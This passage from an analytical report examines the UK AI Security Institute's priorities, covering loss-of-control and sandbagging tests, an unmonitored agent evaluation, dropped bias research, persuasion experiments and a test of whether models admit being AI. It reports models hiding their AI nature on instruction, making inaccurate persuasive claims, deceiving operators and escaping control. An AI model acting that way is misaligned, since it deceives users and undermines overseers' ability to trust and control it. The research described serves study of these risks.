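Burnham also told the committee that AI had assisted a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks make AI feel urgent, but they are evidence of misuse, which is a separate problem from loss of control. Preventing one would not necessarily prevent the other. By presenting the two together, Burnham made the case for action more persuasive but blurred the distinction that the institute had spent three years working on.

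The letter mattered most as support for Burnham's diplomacy. Human control became the central principle of the agreement he wanted from the G20 in 2027, which would also include independent checks on developers. He did not use the letter to announce a British law or a compulsory test for recursive self-improvement. Burnham acknowledged that a summit a year away would be a slow response if the directors were right about the speed of progress.

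### Growth and priority

A sceptic could still argue that funds and warnings require little commitment from the institute. The Alignment Project pays people outside the institute, partly with other funders' money. A letter takes a few days to write, and this one suited a Prime Minister who wanted AI at the top of his G20 agenda. Neither shows how many of the institute's staff work on loss of control, or which work gets priority when it competes with cyber tests for the same engineers.

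The strong personal views of the institute's leaders don't settle whether this work shrank or grew, either. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He had joined the institute as a research director in 2024 and contributed to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, expressed a broader worry about how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Leaders with these worries would be unlikely to let the subject disappear, but they could still fail to get enough staff for it.

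The reply is right about priority, but the original complaint is still wrong. By March 2025 the institute was recruiting for two teams working on harms that involve no human wrongdoer, and by the end of 2026 it had published results on whether models can escape control and whether they are inclined to.

The July incident is rare evidence of the institute's priorities in daily practice, and it reflects badly on them. The institute had been recruiting specialists in containing untrustworthy AI for more than a year and had published guidelines on isolating agents during tests, yet its cyber staff ran powerful models on the open internet without live monitoring. The specialists' advice may not have reached the cyber team, or the team may have been in a hurry. AISI said that it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so the lapse may have been confined to one kind of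 test. It promised live monitoring and planned an independent review by METR, and whether both happen will be better evidence of its priorities than another grant would be.

How the institute divides its testing time would be an even better measure. It often has only a short time with an unreleased model, so its staff must choose which tests to run first and which to leave out. The institute could publish which kinds of test it completed on each model before release, without the scores. If it always finished the cyber tests and often skipped those for sabotage or sandbagging, the sceptic would have a strong case. Figures for each team's computing time would also help, because long tests of agents are expensive and managers have to ration them.

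It would also help to know whether developers act on the results. Anthropic has described how the institute's attacks on its filters led it to improve them, so the work on safeguards has practical effects. If a company described delaying or retraining a model because the institute found it too inclined to deceive its operators, that would show that the work on loss of control has similar effects.

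The Center for AI Policy's worry about ordinary malfunctions remains largely unanswered. Such malfunctions involve no hidden aims, so tests for self-replication or deception would not find them. Engineers would need to test the particular model with the equipment it controls, under the conditions where a mistake would do the most harm. None of the institute's published work on loss of control includes such tests.

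## What happened to the work on harms to society

Before February 2025 the institute had done a little research on bias, and it had started moving to other subjects a year before Kyle said it would not focus on bias. This history is relevant to Birtwistle's complaint that ministers had dropped bias as a research subject. The rest of the institute's work on harms to society continued under new headings and produced one of its largest studies.

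### The bias research before 2025

The UK government's February 2024 account of the institute's approach to evaluations describes two small studies of bias that staff prepared for the Bletchley summit. In one, they repeated a 2023 experiment in which Bianchi and colleagues found that image generators produce stereotypes when a prompt describes a person's character or circumstances. Staff gave the same prompts to newer models and took the first 12 images from each. These models made sharper pictures but still produced stereotypes. The prompt "a poor white person" sometimes still produced mostly non-white faces.

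The other study used a new test. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model play each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. If a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model suggested diplomacy in 93% of cases and work as a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. Staff chose career advice because they could use differences in earnings to measure the cost of the bias.

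This is the kind of test that critics of the renaming wanted, because it examines a general-purpose model and involves no attacker. But the government presented both studies as demonstrations for a broad audience and said they were not "robust evaluations research". The figures it published for career advice come from a single example.

The same document shows that the institute was already changing direction. Staff planned to follow the bias studies with more realistic tests, focused on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe. Its description of Summerfield's workstream on societal impacts did not mention bias, and neither did the one in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) four days earlier.

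By October 2024 the team studying harms to society was examining questions such as whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The team had also begun to consider "criminal misuse and social destabilisation". So the institute had started to consider crime under its old name, four months before Kyle announced its crime work in Munich.

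This record suggests that ministers withdrew a promise in 2025 but had little existing work to end. The founding paper had promised to look at biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and staff had produced two demonstrations. After that, the institute published almost nothing on the subject. None of the 97 posts that the AI Security Institute lists from February 2024 to October 2026 has a title or summary about bias or discrimination. Staff published few of their results in 2024, so they may have tested unreleased models for bias and told only the developers.

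The institute started to move away from bias under a Conservative government, nine months before Trump won his second election, so neither Kyle nor the new administration in Washington can have caused the move. Kyle's statement did make it harder to return to work on bias. In 2024 the government had said that the institute would survey risks outside its first agenda and build the capacity to work on them, but after February 2025 anyone at the institute who wanted to repeat the career-advice test would have had to explain why, when a minister had written that the institute would not focus on bias.

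### The persuasion experiments

The institute's largest study of harm to society began ten weeks before the renaming and ended three months after it. The study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Several of the researchers worked at the institute, and Summerfield was one of the two senior authors. *Science* published the results on 4 December 2025, the same day the institute published *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers.

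Each participant used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

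Talking to a model changed participants' opinions more than reading what it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Size helped a little, and models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The training developers add afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

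Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This improved a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but the model choosing the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so this system depended on a large company's product.

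In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than one point, although many people fear that AI will tailor political messages to each voter. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Many of the claims were wrong. With that instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The institute suggests that a model trying to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones.

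The participants were paid volunteers, and the institute said it was unclear how many people would choose to have such conversations in ordinary life. Two experiments from 2026 help with that question. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, researchers had models ask participants to sign one of eight real British petitions. They counted only people who completed the signing process, and still found a sizable effect.

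The other experiment tested eight weeks of hidden persuasion about universal basic income and found little effect. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times as much as the hidden attempts. The hidden attempts may have had little effect because participants seldom had a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The institute's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot could influence people who mostly use it for other things.

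### Emotional support and hidden machines

The institute also studied people's attachment to chatbots. In December 2025 it reported a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the figure as "over a third of UK citizens", which is slightly more than the survey found.

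A survey of chatbot use can't show whether people benefit from it. The institute says many users describe good experiences, and that there have also been prominent cases of harm. It has also run large randomised trials, including some that measure emotional dependence. These trials should be better evidence of how chatbots affect people.

The institute was already studying whether AI should pretend to be human before it was renamed. In September 2024 it published a survey of more than a thousand people, most of whom thought AI systems should disclose that they are not human and should avoid expressing emotions. The AI Security Institute now lists the survey under "Human Influence" on its website.

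In June 2026 the institute published a test of whether models admit to being AI, described in *RealityTest* (2026). Staff first asked 503 people in Britain whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or a machine, and 63% said they had. Most cases involved customer service. Staff added rarer and more serious examples, such as scams and fake dating profiles, from Reddit discussions.

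They then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what each person would say next to find out. This produced 3,152 written or spoken replies in English, French, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others were questions such as "Are you married?" or requests for a video call.

For the main test, staff used only the direct questions, because a model that won't answer those fails even a minimal standard of honesty. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without telling it what to say about being an AI. Another model then judged whether the tested model had clearly disclosed that it was an AI.

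| | Text models | Speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 17 | 6 |
| Lowest rate of disclosure | 8% | 10% |
| Highest rate of disclosure | 92% | 57% |
| Variation due to the wording of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Variation due to the choice of model | 18% | 10% |

*RealityTest*, a shorter account on the AI Security Institute's website, reports that adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rate at which even the best models disclosed that they were AI to between 3% and 27%. A company that wants customers to think they are talking to a person can therefore prevent most disclosures with a one-sentence instruction.

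Of the institute's three studies, this one came closest to testing whether models treat groups of people differently. Language explained only 1–3% of the variation, so models did not seem much less honest with, say, Hindi speakers than with English speakers. That is a useful finding about equal treatment, though staff had not set out to study discrimination.

### Grants for making society more resilient

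The institute also paid outside researchers to study wider risks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for research on how society could adapt to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* said that the institute had so far concentrated on models, but that the dangers also depend on the systems and infrastructure around them.

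Applications to the scheme opened in October 2024. Its first phase was worth £4 million, as the reporter Tom Quinn wrote at the time. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses cyber-attacks to illustrate how systemic research differs from testing models. Testing can show that a model is able to help with an attack, while systemic research examines how well essential infrastructure would withstand one and how to strengthen it.

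The institute announced the 20 winners on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after changing its name. More than 300 teams had applied. External reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those 82, and the institute made the final choice. Each project could get up to £200,000.

Most of the winners listed in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* were universities. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London would study how workplaces can guard against AI risks. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute would examine how disinformation during a security incident can lead to public disorder. Other projects dealt with AI in courts and hospitals, and with models that can work out where somebody took a photograph.

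Several grants addressed ordinary malfunctions, which worried the Center for AI Policy and which the institute's own tests for loss of control don't cover. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner organisation would study AI in high-hazard industries. A team at Coventry University would study the risks of developing self-driving vehicles with artificial data. At Nottingham, Carl Macrae would work on ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. These small research grants don't amount to a testing programme, but the institute chose them after ministers had renamed it the AI Security Institute.

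None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, though the projects on courts and hospitals could well cover them. The renaming is unlikely to be the reason, because neither subject was among the examples in the October 2024 call. Those were misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents.

The institute's list of posts up to October 2026 has no title announcing a second phase of the programme or the results of the first, so it is unclear whether the institute spent the other £4.5 million. Meanwhile, the much larger Alignment Project had chosen 60 grantees, so alignment had become the bigger subject for outside research.

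### What the new headings leave out

In 2023 "societal impacts" covered almost any harm AI might do as it spread through society, including unfair treatment. The AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda divided most of that subject between two teams. The human influence team studies how talking to an AI system affects people, mostly through controlled experiments. The societal resilience team studies how businesses, public services and individuals come to rely on AI, and what could go wrong on a large scale.

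Neither heading easily covers a job applicant whom a model has ranked last because of their name. The applicant never talked to the model, so it has not influenced them. The employer's software is running normally, so nothing has failed from the employer's point of view. The resilience team planned to focus on places where people encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to", which fits the applicant's situation, but unequal treatment is not among the examples of large-scale risks that the team planned to model.

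| Question | Heading in 2023 | Heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a chatbot change people's political views? | Societal impacts | Human influence |
| Does advice from a chatbot leave people better or worse off? | Societal impacts | Human influence |
| Does the advice differ with the user's sex or class? | Societal impacts | None |
| Does a model favour some groups when it helps with hiring or lending? | Societal impacts | None |
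| Could widespread reliance on AI make essential services fail? | None | Societal resilience |

The 2025 agenda includes one question about groups. Staff had designed a game in which one player tries to work out another's gender by chatting with them, and the other player may lie. A chatbot can play either part. Staff hoped to learn, among other things, whether AI can deceive some groups of people more easily than others. The answer would show which groups are most vulnerable to manipulation, but not whether AI gives some groups worse advice.

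In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI still listed "societal impacts" among its subjects. The examples it gave were AI's ability to influence people and its integration into critical sectors, and no longer included bias.

The institute published more social research after the renaming than before it. It lists one post from before February 2025 under human influence and four from afterwards, including a study of sycophancy, the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear. The category's share of all posts rose from 4% to just under 6%. Other posts covered productivity at work and the tasks that people give to AI agents. Overall, work on harms to society therefore did not shrink, which makes the absence of research on bias more noticeable.

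### Whether the institute should test for bias

The best defence of leaving bias out is that the institute has few specialists and should use them for work that others can't do. The UK government had already told it, in its founding paper, to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. In October 2024 the institute listed avoiding duplication among its reasons for choosing subjects.

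Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes rare skills and sometimes secret information, but many researchers can test for bias, as the winners of the Fairness Innovation Challenge showed with job applications. Officials elsewhere in the UK government also publish guidance on bias, including *AI Insights Large Language Models (LLMs) Bias*, which warns that using biased models in hiring, medicine, education or law can spread individual prejudices through whole systems.

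Delay is also more dangerous with weapons. If researchers discover a month after release that a model gives women worse career advice, the developer can correct the model, although some people will already have followed the advice. But once a model has given someone instructions for a weapon, nobody can take those instructions back.

But the institute did not apply this defence to its other social research. The persuasion experiments used models that were already on the market or free to download. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts), a similar survey on emotional support from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 31% of regular users had turned to language models for it. *Is This a Bot?* (Wynne) tested eight leading models and found that all obeyed instructions to hide that they were AI. The institute could afford large samples and good staff, but these studies did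 not depend on its special access. If it could justify doing them, it could have justified research on bias.

Supporters of bias testing can also point to the "priority access to top models" that the AI Security Institute advertises. No other public body in Britain appears to have anything comparable. Universities can test a model once it is public, but by then companies may already be building products on it. Academic publishing is also slow. The persuasion researchers finished collecting data in May 2025 and their article appeared in *Science* seven months later, by which time a developer may have replaced the model.

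A basic test before release would take few resources. In October 2024 the institute estimated that quick automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. The career-advice test is well suited to this because staff have already designed it and can run it without human participants. It would use some of their limited time with an unreleased model, but it would not need specialists in biology or hacking.

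Early access would help much less with discrimination by a particular bank or employer, because the institute does not see that organisation's data, rules or software. The case for involving the institute is therefore strongest for the narrow task of checking whether a new general-purpose model treats similar people differently and telling the developer before release. Unless staff already do this in private, the public must rely on the developer's claims about bias when a model goes on sale.
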